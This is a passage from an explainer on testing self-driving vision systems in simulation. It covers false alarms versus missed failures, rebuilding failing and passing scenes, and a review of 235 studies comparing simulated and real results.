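More runs help only up to a point. With ten runs per scene, almost all of the 40 appear, but the 10 badly matched scenes still produce no failure, and 17% of the dismissed failures are still real. To reduce that figure further, the tester has to improve the match by measuring the conditions in the rebuilt scene, because even a purpose-built rain rig may not deliver the rainfall shown on its controls.

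A system's success in the rebuilt scene is stronger evidence that the original failure was false if the tester has also traced that failure to an artefact, for example by testing the snow and the artefact separately. Without such a comparison, the success shows only that the system can handle a similar scene.

When the failure does recur, the defect matters whether or not the original image was realistic. But it may be a different defect. On the rebuilt snowy road, the system might miss the pedestrian because of a reflection on the windscreen rather than the snow. A run on the same road without snow would help to separate the two causes.

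### False alarms and false confidence

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways the gap between simulation and reality can mislead a tester. A false alarm is a simulated failure that doesn't recur in reality, and it leads engineers to fix an artefact of the simulator. False confidence arises when the simulator is easier than reality and a real failure never appears in simulation. These correspond closely to false failures and missed failures.

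Rebuilding only the failing scenes can expose false alarms but not false passes. If a synthetic snow image leaves the lane markings bare, the vision system passes, and nobody would think to rebuild the scene. The tester therefore has to rebuild some passing scenes too, and a small random sample may not be enough. If 2% of the passing scenes conceal a real failure, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. It is better to choose passing scenes in which the generator probably made the task too easy.

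This comparison is still necessary when the visual gap is smaller. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that reducing a discrepancy does not by itself show that the driving system behaves the same way in simulation and reality, or that simulated and physical tests reach the same verdict. A generator could bring its images closer to real photographs by matching the colour of snow exactly, but if it left visible the road markings that real snow would cover, the verdict would still be wrong.

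The in-car study provides a small test of this. Sorokin and Friedl used a neural network to give their rendered images the colours and blur of a real photograph. The statistical distance to the real images (FID) fell from 159.5 to 151.9, and agreement between the system's answers rose by 2.6%. The change helped a little, perhaps because objects that were hard to see in reality also became hard to see in the altered renderings. They also tried more photorealistic image generators, but these sometimes moved the driver's arms or shifted the viewpoint, which made the resulting images of little use for checking the original verdict.

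### How often researchers make the comparison

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality and the rest only measure it. Some form of measurement or validation appears in 222 of the 235, and 132 compare simulated results directly with real ones.

Most of these comparisons cover only part of the chain from image to outcome. Only the 61 studies mentioned earlier combine more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Measuring only the images can show that they became more realistic, but not that the car now detects pedestrians it used to miss, and a difference in crash outcomes alone doesn't identify its cause.

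Fully physical references are also uncommon. In 55 studies, the reference combined a real scene, real sensing and real vehicle control, and 50 of those studies included experiments with a physical vehicle or hardware. The other five relied on recorded data, which can't show how the car's reactions would change the next image.

Safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses appear in 34 of the 235 studies. Only eight report how often tests passed or failed, or how often the automated system disengaged.
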